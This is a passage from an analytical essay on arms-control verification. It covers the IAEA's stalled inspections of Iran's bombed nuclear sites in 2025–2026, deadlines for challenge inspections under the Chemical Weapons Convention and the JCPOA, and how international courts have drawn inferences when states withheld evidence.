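On 9 September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement in Cairo on procedures for inspecting all of Iran's declared facilities, including the bombed ones. Iran also agreed to report on the bombed plants and the uranium in them. Grossi called the deal "an important step in the right direction", according to World Nuclear News' *Iran, IAEA agree to resume cooperation*.

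In October and November inspectors made ten visits to sites the attacks had not damaged, three to the Bushehr nuclear power plant and seven to facilities in Tehran. Iran sent no report on the bombed plants and did not let inspectors into them. On 20 November the Board voted 19 to 3, with 12 abstentions, to demand information about the uranium and the bombed sites, according to JURIST's *International Atomic Energy Agency demands Iran disclose nuclear status* (2025). The same day, Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated.

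The cancellation changed less than it seemed to, because Iran had not carried out the part of the agreement that dealt with bombed sites, and it kept admitting inspectors to sites that had not been bombed until the next war.

### The uranium that inspectors lost track of

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report of 4 June, lists 22 declared nuclear facilities in Iran. They fall into three groups:

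| Group | Facilities | Inspections since the June 2025 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Hit in June 2025 (8) | Fordow enrichment plant, two enrichment plants at Natanz, four conversion and fuel plants at Isfahan, unfinished reactor at Khondab | None |
| Not hit in June 2025 (13) | Four facilities in Tehran, four research reactors at Isfahan, waste storage at Karaj, three units at Bushehr, unfinished power plant at Darkhovin | All but Darkhovin by late February 2026, only Bushehr since then |
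| Whereabouts unknown (1) | Isfahan enrichment plant | None |

Iran told the agency in February 2026 that attackers had also hit the Isfahan enrichment plant, but did not say whether the plant had held any uranium. Diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel network at Isfahan, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The agency does not know its exact location.

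The agency estimated that Iran had 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium when the attacks began. The most worrying part was 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60 percent uranium-235, a short step from the roughly 90 percent used in weapons. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of it, and the agency estimated the rest. Its yardstick for one bomb is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, so the stock would be enough for about ten:

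440.9 kg × 0.60 ÷ 25 kg ≈ 10.6

Murphy (2026) wrote in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* that the agency believed more than 200 kilograms of Iran's highly enriched uranium remained at one site. That alone would be enough for nearly five bombs. Nobody outside Iran has been able to check whether the rest survived the bombing, or where it is.

The agency calls this a loss of "continuity of knowledge". Inspectors normally use seals, cameras and records to track nuclear material between visits. After a long gap, they have to find and measure all of it again. If some of the uranium is missing, they also have to work out whether bombs destroyed it or somebody removed it.

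### The letter of 2 February and the war that followed

On 29 January 2026 the IAEA warned Iran that without reports and access it could not conclude that Iran had diverted no uranium. In a letter of 2 February, quoted by the IAEA, Iran replied that attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable", and that carrying them out would be "inconsistent with Iran's essential security considerations". Iran added that removing the threats would create the conditions for more cooperation.

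The letter claims that inspections are too dangerous, that illegal attacks have changed Iran's obligations, and that Iran must protect its secrets. These claims need separate answers, because a reason that justifies postponing a visit may not justify withholding a document.

Grossi answered the next day that Iran could not make its cooperation conditional on the end of "perceived threats". On 26 February he attended talks between Iran and the United States in Geneva, and technical discussions were due to follow in Vienna the next week. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, which showed that the threat was real, whatever the legal merits of Iran's letter.

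Satellite images from March showed damage to the entrance buildings of an enrichment plant at Natanz, severe damage to a heavy water plant at Khondab, and damage to a structure about 350 metres from the Bushehr reactor. Iran counts 17 waves of strikes on its safeguarded sites in 2025 and 2026, according to Iran Daily's *US, Israel to blame for war crimes*.

### Was it too dangerous to inspect?

Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, made the claim about danger most fully on 9 September 2026, when he told the Board that safe access to the bombed facilities was "materially impossible" (Najafi 2026, *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*). He pointed out that the agency itself had stopped inspections and withdrawn its staff for safety reasons.

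Fighting was still going on. That week the United States destroyed five Iranian oil tankers and Iran struck American targets in Jordan (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). No responsible inspectorate would send people into a tunnel that might be bombed while they were inside.

But Iran admitted inspectors to Bushehr on 1–3 June, even after reporting four attacks on the site in March and April. They returned on 12–15 September, three days after Najafi's speech. Bushehr is not a perfect comparison for the enrichment sites, because the United States had threatened Iran's nuclear facilities and the enrichment sites were the most likely targets. Still, it shows that Iran could arrange a visit during the war when it wanted to.

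The claim is weaker for the eight months between the two wars. Inspectors went to Tehran, Karaj and Bushehr in that time, but to none of the bombed sites. In early February the agency told Iran that it had seen regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored its most highly enriched uranium. Inspectors could probably have reached the tunnels too.

Western governments, citing the agency, say in the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026) that there is "no current technical or nuclear safety reason" to keep inspectors out. That covers hazards such as radiation, but not the risk of another air raid. The United States, which joined the statement, could do more than the agency to reduce that risk.

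The danger to inspectors also cannot explain why Iran sent no written report, because an official in Tehran could state how much uranium survived without an inspector going near a bombed building.

### Do illegal attacks release Iran from its obligations?

Iran's complaint about the attacks themselves has strong support. The IAEA's General Conference, which includes all the agency's member states, had long held that an armed attack on peaceful nuclear facilities violates the UN Charter. Grossi reminded the Board of this on the first day of the bombing.

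Being attacked does not in itself entitle Iran to stop accounting for its uranium. Iran made its safeguards agreement with the IAEA, which did not attack it. Other countries, including Iran's neighbours, also rely on the agency's checks.

Najafi sought a legal basis in Articles 61 and 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Under Article 61, a state can rely on impossibility if something indispensable to carrying out a treaty has permanently disappeared or been destroyed. If the impossibility is temporary, it can justify only suspending the treaty. Article 62 covers an unforeseen, fundamental change in the circumstances on which the parties based their consent, if the change radically transforms what they still have to do under the treaty.

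Neither article covers the whole refusal. The bombing may have destroyed centrifuges, but Iran can still report their destruction and let inspectors check it, as the agency had asked. A war can make some visits temporarily impossible, which is a reason to postpone them.

Najafi also said Iran had "neither stopped nor suspended" its obligations but was unable to perform them. This claim is hard to reconcile with the law of July 2025, or with his own argument that international law allowed a suspension.

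The agency's position is sounder but also needs qualification. Its inspectors stopped work during the bombing in both wars, so "under any circumstances" cannot mean that visits must continue through an air raid. The phrase makes sense as a description of Iran's obligation. Iran still owes the information and the access, and must provide each as soon as it can.

### When the secret is also the evidence

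Iran explained its concern about secrecy more clearly in a letter that the agency described in its report of 13 November 2026. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Liechtenstein, 2026) reports that Iran had objected to an American offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme. Iran wanted assurance that nobody would disclose, misuse or exploit what inspectors learned.

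This was a reasonable thing to ask. American intelligence had used UNSCOM to spy on Iraq, and the United States has a seat on the IAEA's Board. Reuters and the Associated Press both obtained the confidential November report on the day the agency sent it to member states. Such reports contain much less than an inspector's notes, and the Board often publishes them later, but a leak that fast would not reassure a government that feared air strikes.

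There is less reason to think that inspectors guided the bombing. Najafi did not accuse them of supplying targets in his September speech. Natanz and Fordow had been publicly known for many years, and the attackers had their own satellites and spies. In an earlier speech, on 10 June, he stressed that the first attack had come the day after the Board's resolution (Najafi, 2026, *Statement of H.E. Mr. Reza Najafi before adoption of the resolution*). The timing gives Iran good reason to resent the Board, but it is poor evidence that inspectors helped plan the attack.

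Iran now most wants to hide the location of its surviving uranium, which an attacker would want to know, but inspectors cannot verify the uranium without learning where it is. Managed access therefore cannot remove the whole risk, although it could limit how many people learn the location and how much they write down.

Iran's safeguards agreement covers this kind of problem in Article 76(d), which deals with limiting access in unusual circumstances. The agency said in February that it was ready to discuss arrangements for the bombed sites but had received no sign that Iran was willing to start. It also offered to hold its examination of the Isfahan enrichment plant's design at the headquarters of Iran's atomic energy organisation in Tehran instead of at the plant.

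Iran's reasons apply with different force to each thing the agency wanted:

| Request | Risk to inspectors | Risk of exposing a target |
|---|---|---|
| Written report on the uranium and bombed plants | None | High if it gives current locations |
| Design information for the Isfahan plant, examined in Tehran | Much lower than at the plant | High if the plant survived and its location is secret |
| Visits to unbombed facilities | Varies with the fighting | Usually low, since inspectors already know them |
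| Visits to bombed facilities | High during strikes | High where uranium or equipment survived |

Iran could have started by giving inspectors information that revealed no new target, such as a list of what the bombs had destroyed. Instead, it refused every request about the bombed sites, which made its concern about secrecy look more like an excuse.

### The June deal

The United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum in mid-June 2026. According to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026), it set out broad agreements in principle to end the war. Grossi said on 24 June that inspections would go ahead and that he was working on the practical arrangements.

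It is less clear that the memorandum required Iran to open the bombed sites. Shortly before the signing, negotiators had been aiming for a preliminary deal that would leave nuclear issues for later, according to The Algemeiner's *First IAEA Report on Iran’s Nuclear Program Since February Shows Little Change*. Grossi's remark shows that he expected access, but that the practical terms were still open. The memorandum did not specify which parts of Fordow inspectors could enter, or on what date.

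The deal soon broke down. Najafi said the United States violated it after three weeks by resuming its attacks. In the period covered by the agency's next report, Iran gave inspectors no access to any nuclear facility, not even Bushehr.

### Did the Board make a second finding?

On 10 June 2026, a week before the deal, the Board adopted another resolution by 21 votes to 3, with 10 abstentions. The Board had already found Iran non-compliant on 12 June 2025, the day before the bombing began, because Iran had failed to cooperate over undeclared locations. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) mistakenly dates that finding to June 2026 and attributes it to Iran's refusal to open the bombed sites.

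In its June 2026 resolution, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (IAEA, 2026), the Board "recalls" the earlier failures that constituted non-compliance and "deeply regrets" that Iran has not remedied them. It counts the lack of access to previously declared uranium as part of that continued failure and makes no separate finding about the bombed sites. The resolution's sponsors also treated the matter as a continuation of the earlier non-compliance. In the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), they accused Iran of "further deepening its non-compliance".

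Iran's defence depends on when the alleged violations began. According to IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026), foreign ministry spokesman Esmaeil Baghaei argued that they resulted from the June 2025 attacks. The attacks could explain some of the missing inspections since then, but they cannot explain unanswered questions about Varamin and Turquzabad that were already years old.

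On 9 September 2026 the Board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council, the first such report on Iran in 20 years. Russia, China and Niger voted against. According to the UK government, the four Western sponsors said the Board had repeatedly put off this step to give Iran time to change course. Despite the delay, inspectors had not returned to the bombed sites.

The report to the Council imposed no new sanctions, and Russia and China could veto any that other members proposed. Iran could therefore keep refusing with few immediate consequences from the Council.

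### Protecting targets without rewarding refusal

Two weeks after the vote, Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, told Fox News that "we are willing to submit ourselves to verification" as part of a diplomatic agreement. Such a deal might end the threats and make inspections safe. But Iran would also be trading access that it already owed under its 1974 agreement for concessions.

Iran repeated its condition in November. It told the agency that the situation would not change until its "root causes" were addressed, and cited the US president's public threats to attack Iranian nuclear facilities again. The agency suggested "technical and gradual measures" for bringing inspectors back. At the Board's meeting on 19 November, the four Western powers accused Iran of "stonewalling", Murphy reported. Najafi replied that blaming Iran reversed cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects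 unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). Four days later, a senior member of parliament called the request to inspect the bombed sites "entirely unreasonable", according to Press TV's *Tehran rejects IAEA’s ‘entirely unreasonable’ inspection of bombed nuclear sites* (2026).

If the Board accepted Iran's condition, Iran could keep inspectors away from enough uranium for ten bombs for as long as an enemy kept threatening the country. The United States could prolong the gap in inspections just by making more threats. Other governments would learn that an attack, or even a credible threat of one, could excuse them from reporting their most dangerous material.

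Ignoring Iran's fear would also do harm. Iran declared the Isfahan enrichment plant on 12 June 2025 and says the plant was then attacked. The attackers may already have known about the tunnels, but other governments could still conclude that declaring a plant makes it a target. Inspectors depend on such declarations, so attacks on declared sites make their work harder in other countries too.

The fairest judgement is that war justified postponing visits to particular places while strikes were likely, but not refusing for a year and a half to discuss how those visits could happen, or withholding even a partial account of the uranium. The attackers should bear the blame for the first interruption, but Iran's choices explain much of the delay since.

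The dispute had made no progress by early December. Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said that the IAEA had no inspectors in Iran and that the country's Leader had not authorised talks, according to Press TV's *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026). He also said that Iran had the expertise to rebuild its damaged nuclear installations. If Iran rebuilds them before inspectors return, the work may remove much of what the inspectors are looking for, as rebuilding did at Parchin.

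## Setting deadlines for disputed access

Iran could put off inspections of its bombed sites for a year and a half partly because its safeguards agreement sets no date for ending a dispute over access. The IAEA's special inspections of suspicious places have no such deadline either. The state must open the place "as promptly as possible" after consultations, which allows the state to delay indefinitely, according to FDD's *Politics vs. Protocol* (2019). The agency has invoked special inspections only twice, in Romania in 1992 and North Korea in 1993.

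Two other agreements do set deadlines. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives a state about five days to open a suspected site, and the JCPOA gave Iran 24 days.

### Challenge inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the production, storage and use of chemical weapons. Its 193 members belong to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, whose inspectors routinely visit sites that members have declared. The convention provides for "challenge inspections" of any other place that comes under suspicion.

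Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member request an inspection of "any facility or location" in another member state (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*). No class of site is exempt. The requesting member must provide the information behind its suspicion. It sends the request to the OPCW's director-general, who prepares an inspection team, and to the 41-member Executive Council.

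The inspection goes ahead unless, within 12 hours, three-quarters of all Council members vote to stop it because they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. With the 41 seats reported in Space War's *Western powers seek condemnation of Syria over sarin attacks* (2020), that takes 31 votes. The accuser and the accused may not vote. If both sit on the Council, 31 of the other 39 members must vote to stop the inspection, so nine abstentions are enough to let it go ahead.

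Part X of the convention's Verification Annex, in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, sets the timetable. The hours run from the team's arrival at an agreed airport or border crossing. For a site that the state never declared, the latest times are:

| Hour | What must happen by then |
|---|---|
| 12 hours before arrival | The OPCW tells the state which site the team will inspect |
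| 12 | The state starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 | The state accepts the boundary in the request or proposes another |
| 36 | The state brings the team to the boundary, and inspectors start watching the exits |
| 108 | The state lets the team in |
| 192 | The inspection ends, unless the state agrees to more time |

If the two sides still disagree about the boundary after 72 hours at the site, the state's boundary applies. This is a smaller concession than it seems, because the state's boundary must enclose the whole requested area, and the state must give access inside that area anyway.

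With the minimum notice, a state has up to five days between learning which site the inspectors want to see and opening it. During the first day, vehicles can leave unrecorded. For up to another day, the state may be the only one keeping a record. Once the inspectors reach the boundary, they can film the exits and search departing vehicles, within limits, but they may not search people on foot or in private cars. They also cannot freeze activity at the site, because their monitoring must not unreasonably hamper its normal work.

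These gaps would ruin a search for documents, because four clerks could carry the papers out of a building in less than half an hour. The gaps matter less in a search for chemical weapons, because a production plant is hard to dismantle in five days and chemicals can leave residues. Inspectors can take air, soil, wipe and effluent samples along the boundary as soon as they arrive, up to three days before they enter.

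### What the state may hide, and what it owes in return

Inside the site, the inspectors and the state negotiate managed access to particular places. The state may cover equipment, log off computers and remove sensitive papers from offices. It may also limit laboratory tests to checking for listed chemicals or their breakdown products. In exceptional cases, it can admit only one inspector at a time to part of the site.

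Another option is to let the inspectors choose a fixed number of buildings to enter. Suppose they may enter 10 of 40 and have no idea which to pick. If one building holds chemical weapons, they have a 25 percent chance of choosing it. If three do, the chance of choosing at least one is about 59 percent. Without a good tip, the method therefore works much better against a large programme than against a single hidden room.

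Unlike the Additional Protocol, the convention expressly allows a state to protect national security in these ways. But the state may not use this right to conceal a violation. If it gives less than full access, it must make "every reasonable effort" to settle the suspicion by other means, such as lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look into a room from the doorway. Iraq had no such duty under the 1996 modalities.

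The timetable has no deadline for entry to a particular room. The inspection can last at most 84 hours unless the state agrees to extend it, so a state could dispute access to one room until the inspectors have to leave. The inspectors' report must assess how much access and cooperation they received, and the Council then considers whether the state violated the convention.

### The Iran deal's 24 days

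The JCPOA's procedure is in section Q of its first annex, which is part of the UN Security Council's *UNSC Res 2231*, adopted in July 2015. It applied to places Iran had not declared, and worked as follows:

1. The IAEA told Iran the basis for its concern and asked for an explanation.
2. If the explanation did not resolve the concern, the agency could request access, giving its reasons in writing. This started the 24 days.
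3. Iran and the agency had 14 days to agree on access or on another way to settle the question.
4. If they failed, the deal's Joint Commission had up to seven days to consult and advise on what Iran should do.
5. Iran then had three days to do it.

The commission had eight members: Iran, the six powers and the European Union. Under *Annex IV*, published by the EU's diplomatic service, the commission had to meet within three days of a request for consultations on access, and five votes were enough for a decision. Iran Watch's *How Will Inspections Work in Iran under the Nuclear Deal?* pointed out that Iran, Russia and China could not block a decision without the support of a Western member. But the United States, Britain, France, Germany and the EU had exactly five votes, so all of them had to agree unless Iran, Russia or China voted with them.

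The Western members lost their majority when the United States left the deal in 2018. The annex had no rule reducing the number of votes required if a member left, so the four remaining Western members needed a vote from Russia, China or Iran itself.

NIAC, an Iranian-American advocacy group that supported the deal, called the commission's decisions binding in *Verification Under the Iran Deal*. The Carnegie Endowment, a think-tank, noted that the commission's members would only "advise" on the necessary means. The deal's wording supports both readings, because after the members had advised, Iran "would implement the necessary means". If Iran refused, the commission could not make it comply. The other members could only use the deal's general dispute procedure, which could end with them leaving the deal.

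Section Q did not exempt military sites, although Alterman wrote in *JCPOA Provisions for Access to Suspect Sites* that it did. The section barred the agency from making requests "aimed at interfering with Iranian military or other national security activities", which restricted the purpose of a visit but not where inspectors could go.

### Was 24 days too long?

Critics of the deal wanted inspectors to go anywhere at any time. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Delayed Inspections* argued that the outline announced in April 2015 had suggested such access, but that the final text was very different. The Algemeiner's *Iran Could Stall IAEA Inspectors More Than 78 Days Under Nuclear Deal* reached its figure by adding the general dispute procedure to the 24-day deadline for access. Those extra weeks would come after Iran had missed that deadline, so they measure how long Iran could delay the consequences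 of refusing access.

Alterman made the stronger criticism that Iran had no deadline for its first explanation and that the 24 days did not begin until the agency requested access. He cited an article by Hillel Fradkin and Lewis Libby, who expected Iran to say it needed time to gather experts and equipment. However, nothing in section Q prevented the agency from treating a long silence as a failed explanation and requesting access.

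NIAC answered that no other international agreement gave the IAEA a similar way to force access to suspicious sites. The Additional Protocol sets no deadline for resolving a dispute when a state refuses access, so a 24-day limit would have been a clear improvement on the eight months that Iran kept inspectors out of Varamin.

How much Iran could have hidden in 24 days depends on what it was hiding. Uranium is difficult to remove completely, and months of clearing at Turquzabad failed to remove it all. Demolition did defeat sampling at Lavisan-Shian. Iran could have tried to demolish a site within 24 days, but satellites would probably have detected the work, which would itself have looked suspicious.

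The JCPOA also banned some work that needs no uranium. In section T, Iran promised not to use computer models of nuclear explosions, and not to develop certain detonation systems or high-speed cameras without the commission's approval. The agency could request access to investigate these and any other "activities inconsistent with the JCPOA". But an engineer can carry a laptop out of a building in a minute, and after a small explosive test without uranium, a crew could remove the instruments and clean up within days.

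Cutting the limit from 24 days to one would have made almost no difference for the laptop. The critics were most clearly right about equipment that takes days to remove and leaves no nuclear traces, such as an X-ray camera, a small explosives chamber or centrifuges that have never held uranium. A five-day limit, as in the Chemical Weapons Convention, would have made it much harder to remove such equipment unnoticed.

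### Why nobody used either procedure

No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention had requested a challenge inspection by 2021, and there is no public sign of a request since. The OPCW still prepares for one, as its *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2022) shows.

There is also no public record of the IAEA using section Q. It is less certain that the agency never used it, because the Joint Commission's work was confidential and Iran could have settled a request within 14 days without anyone announcing it. In the best-documented dispute of those years, over Varamin and Marivan in 2020, the agency relied on the safeguards agreement and the Additional Protocol instead.

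The threat of inspection may have deterred some governments from violations, leaving nothing to inspect, but deterrence cannot explain why nobody used the procedure against Syria. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, but OPCW investigators found that its air force used sarin and chlorine on a village in March 2017, Space War reported. In May 2026, inspectors found undeclared chemical munitions in the country, including rockets of the type used in the 2013 Ghouta attack, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026).

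Political risk better explains why governments hesitate to request challenge inspections. A government that requests one makes a formal accusation and has to share its evidence, which may expose an intelligence source. The Council then reviews whether the government abused its right, and can consider making it pay part of the cost. Asking for clarification is easier, because the accused state simply has to answer within ten days. Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, reported on 23 November 2026 that some members had asked for clarification about Sudan. The Washington Post had reported that Sudan's authorities had a secret stock of chlorine weapons and had tested chlorine bombs. In Iran's case, Alterman thought the powers might not want to endanger the whole deal over one site.

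Governments may also fear that an inspection will find nothing. After five days' warning, an empty building would prove little, but the accused state could present it as proof of innocence, as Iraq did with its palaces in 1998. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the US-led coalition should have requested an inspection instead of bombing Syrian sites on 14 April 2018, a week after the chemical attack in Douma. In theory, a week was long enough to get inspectors into a site, but an inspection that found nothing would have made the bombing harder to justify.

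The IAEA had its own reasons to avoid section Q in 2020. The Protocol gave it a right of access that did not depend on a vote, and the Western members no longer had five votes. The deal's general dispute procedure was also not keeping to its deadline. Britain, France and Germany triggered it on 14 January over Iran's violations, and the first stage was supposed to take 15 days. Iran Watch's *JCPOA Dispute Resolution Mechanism* shows that the participants extended the discussions on 23 January, then indefinitely on 4 February. The agency requested access to Varamin and Marivan between those two dates.

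### Who benefits from a deadlock

The two procedures differ more in their default rules than in their number of days:

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | JCPOA |
|---|---|---|
| Who can start | Any member state | Only the IAEA |
| Vote | 31 of 41 to stop the inspection | 5 of 8 to advise Iran on what to do |
| If there are too few votes | The inspection goes ahead | Iran receives no instruction |
| What the accuser must provide | The information behind its suspicion | Written reasons and relevant information |
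| What the accused must do | Make every reasonable effort to show compliance | Resolve the agency's concerns by agreed means |

Under the convention, the accused state's friends have to organise a very large majority within 12 hours to block an inspection. The JCPOA instead required supporters of an inspection to find the votes, and Iran could vote on its own case, so a site would stay closed if the commission was divided.

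The convention's rule lets a hostile government demand entry to a rival's military base on thin evidence. The JCPOA guarded against this by letting the IAEA, which has its own experts and less reason to harass Iran, decide whether to request access. Alterman saw a risk that a cautious director-general could decline to ask. He suggested that governments could respond by influencing who got the job or by threatening the agency's budget, more than a quarter of which came from the United States. Either method would have damaged the independence that made the agency useful for screening demands for access.

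### Three weeks in Baghdad, three years at Parchin

Neither deadline would have helped much at Iraq's Ministry of Agriculture. UNSCOM's team arrived on 5 July 1992, and the search ended 24 days later, on 29 July. Iraq could have kept the inspectors out for just as long without breaking a 24-day limit like the JCPOA's. If the OPCW's notice had reached Iraq on 5 July, inspectors could have been inside by 10 July. But Iraq would have known where they were going before they landed, whereas UNSCOM came without notice and could watch the doors immediately. For a document search, that surprise mattered more than earlier entry.

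A deadline of either five or 24 days could have made a large difference at Parchin. The IAEA first asked to visit at the end of January 2012, so inspectors would have arrived in early or late February, before Iran had done most of the rebuilding. Instead, they waited until September 2015.

This assumes that Iran would have obeyed, although it was already ignoring the Security Council's demand for access. But a deadline would have made its refusal easier to identify. The long talks that followed had no date after which Iran was officially refusing access. A 24-day limit would have set that date before the end of February 2012.

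## Deciding what a refusal proves

When a deadline passes and a site is still closed, the inspectorate and its member governments have to decide what to conclude. There are three possible conclusions, and each needs different evidence:

| Conclusion | What the inspectorate must show |
|---|---|
| The refusal is itself a breach | The state had a duty to give access, received a proper request and had no valid reason to refuse |
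| Nobody can verify that the state is complying | The closed site could have answered a real question, and nothing else has answered it |
| The state is hiding a violation | There is evidence of the violation itself, to which the refusal may add |

An inspectorate can often establish from letters and dates that a state committed a breach, or that inspectors were unable to verify compliance. To conclude that the state is hiding a violation, the inspectorate may have to draw an adverse inference, which is a conclusion against a party based on its refusal to produce evidence it controls.

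International tribunals have long accepted inferences from a failure to produce evidence. In the 1920s, a commission settling claims between the United States and Mexico held that it could take into account a government's "unexplained" failure to do so. Appeal judges at the World Trade Organization (WTO) later cited that decision. A sensitive-site claim is an explanation, so somebody has to judge whether it is good enough.

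### The orders Britain would not show

The International Court of Justice, the UN court that settles disputes between states, faced this problem in its first case. On 22 October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in the Corfu Channel, off Albania, and 44 sailors died. Britain held Albania responsible. Albania replied that the British squadron had violated its sovereignty by sailing through its waters.

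In *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949), the International Court of Justice asked to see British naval orders called XCU, which a British commander had mentioned in a report. Britain refused, citing naval secrecy, and its witnesses would not answer questions about the orders. The judges wrote that they could not draw from this refusal "any conclusions differing from those to which the actual events gave rise". The ships had kept their main guns in the normal position and had not opened fire even after two of them hit mines. The judges relied on this conduct and found the voyage lawful.

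Britain's plea of secrecy was largely a pretext. After the government released the orders, Carty (2004) studied its papers in *The Corfu Channel Case* and found that ministers and officials mainly feared losing the case. The orders barred the ships from firing first but allowed for a bombardment of an hour or more if Albania fired first. Hartley Shawcross, the Attorney General, warned that disclosure would probably cost Britain its compensation.

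Some passages did contain secrets, such as radio frequencies. But the Admiralty thought the security objections were "not so strong to prevent their being disclosed to the Court alone". Officials also considered handing over the orders with the secret passages blacked out. These were short, so the Foreign Office's legal adviser suggested enlarging the blanks to make the passages look longer. In January 1949 the prime minister, Clement Attlee, decided to withhold the orders altogether.

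If the judges had inferred that the orders would embarrass Britain, they would have been right, but it is much less clear that the orders made the voyage unlawful. British officials disagreed about its legality, and the Court accepted that Britain could sail through the channel partly to test Albania's reaction. Carty concluded that the deception had probably been unnecessary. A government may hide a document because it looks bad, even if the government did not do what it is accused of.

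### What Albania must have seen

The judges were more willing to draw inferences about the mines. They ruled that a state's control of its territory does not prove that it knows about everything that happens there or shift the burden of proof. But that control can stop a victim from obtaining direct evidence, so the judges allowed the victim "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence". The inferences still had to leave "no room for reasonable doubt".

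The case that Albania had known about the mines was built from several facts:

- Both governments agreed that somebody had laid the mines recently.
- Albania had been watching the channel closely and had fired towards British ships there in May 1946.
- The minelayers would have needed at least two hours, and would have passed within about 500 metres of the coast.
- The Court's experts tested the view from an Albanian lookout post on a moonless night, and could see and hear a small, blacked-out ship.
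- After Britain found the mines, Albania protested about the British minesweepers but not about the minefield, and it opened no investigation.

The judges concluded that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge, and that Albania should have warned the ships. But they rejected Britain's claim that Albania had conspired with Yugoslavia to lay them. Britain's main witness to the conspiracy had seen mines being loaded onto Yugoslav ships in a Yugoslav port, which did not prove where those ships had laid them.

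Inspectors outside a closed site are in a similar position to Britain because the state controls the best evidence. They can still build a case from satellite images, purchase records and samples taken elsewhere. Albania's silence strengthened a similar case, but it would have proved very little without the lookout posts and the experts' test.

The Court also ruled that Britain had violated Albanian sovereignty in November 1946 by sweeping the channel without Albania's consent, partly to secure the mines as evidence. Although the judges accepted that Albania's evasions were "extenuating circumstances", they feared that only powerful states would be able to use a right to seize evidence by force.

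### Blacked-out minutes

The Court was more cautious in *Bosnia v. Serbia*, a case about genocide during the Bosnian war of 1992–1995. Serbia had classified parts of its Supreme Defence Council's records as military secrets and blacked them out. Bosnia asked the judges to obtain full copies. It also argued that Serbia, having refused to provide them, should have to disprove its responsibility for the killings.

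The International Court of Justice (2007) did not ask for the full records. The judges noted that Bosnia had plenty of other evidence, especially from the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. They said they had "not failed to note" Bosnia's suggestion that they could draw their own conclusions, but did not announce any. They required "fully conclusive" evidence for such a grave charge. They found that Serbia had failed to prevent genocide at Srebrenica, but not that it had committed genocide.

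The Court's high standard of proof was reasonable, but its reason for not requesting the records was weaker. Bosnia was trying to prove what Serbia's leaders had known and ordered, and other documents, however many, could not replace the minutes of their meetings. In a dissent quoted in IWPR's *Could Key Records Have Altered ICJ Ruling?*, the Court's vice-president, Awn Shawkat al-Khasawneh, regretted how the Court had handled the matter.

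Serbia's motive may have resembled Britain's, though the evidence is second-hand. A press report reposted in memoria.cat's *Srebrenica, la vergonya d'Europa* cites lawyers who said Belgrade had openly asked the war crimes tribunal to keep passages secret to protect its case at the International Court. The judges could have asked to read the passages in private, which would have let them test the secrecy claim without publishing them.

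### The loan terms Canada withheld

The fullest discussion of adverse inference comes from a trade dispute. Brazil complained that Canada was illegally subsidising sales of its regional jets. The WTO panel asked Canada for the terms of a loan its export credit agency had made to support one sale. Canada refused, partly because it considered the terms confidential business information.

In *Canada–Aircraft* (1999), the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that Canada had a duty to answer the panel's request for loan terms and that panels may draw adverse inferences from a refusal. It described such an inference as a reasonable deduction from the facts, not a "punishment". Several facts supported an adverse inference against Canada. Nothing suggested that the terms did not exist or were irrelevant. Canada apparently had them and the public did not, and the panel had rejected Canada's reasons for withholding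 them.

Canada's claim of confidentiality was especially weak. Canada had proposed special rules to protect business secrets, and the panel adopted them with one change that Brazil wanted. Canada then called the rules inadequate and withheld the information, but it later joined Brazil in asking the Appellate Body to apply the same rules in the appeal.

Brazil still lost on this point. The panel had found too little evidence that the loan was a subsidy, even taking Canada's refusal into account. The appeal judges wrote that they "might well have concluded" otherwise, but that the panel had not made a legal error. They also advised panels to warn a government during the case that a refusal could count against it. Inspectors should give the same warning before a deadline, so that the state has a better chance to reconsider.

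### Later judgments

In *Janowiec and Others v. Russia* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights treated a state's refusal to hand over evidence as a separate question from its guilt. The case concerned Russia's investigation of the Katyn massacre, in which Soviet forces killed thousands of Polish prisoners in 1940. Russia refused to give the court its 2004 decision to close the investigation, saying the decision was top secret. The court ruled that this refusal breached Russia's duty to cooperate with it, although the victims' relatives lost their main complaints.

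On 19 November 2026 the International Court of Justice found for the first time that a state had committed genocide, according to AFP's *Myanmar guilty of genocide against Rohingya, says top UN court* (2026). The judgment, *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), discusses Myanmar's lack of cooperation under its own heading, among questions of proof. That discussion takes up four paragraphs, and the next 151 cover the factual evidence, including events in particular villages. The judges could therefore base their finding on much besides Myanmar's conduct in the case. They considered separately whether Myanmar had obeyed the Court's earlier orders.

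### "Not able to verify"

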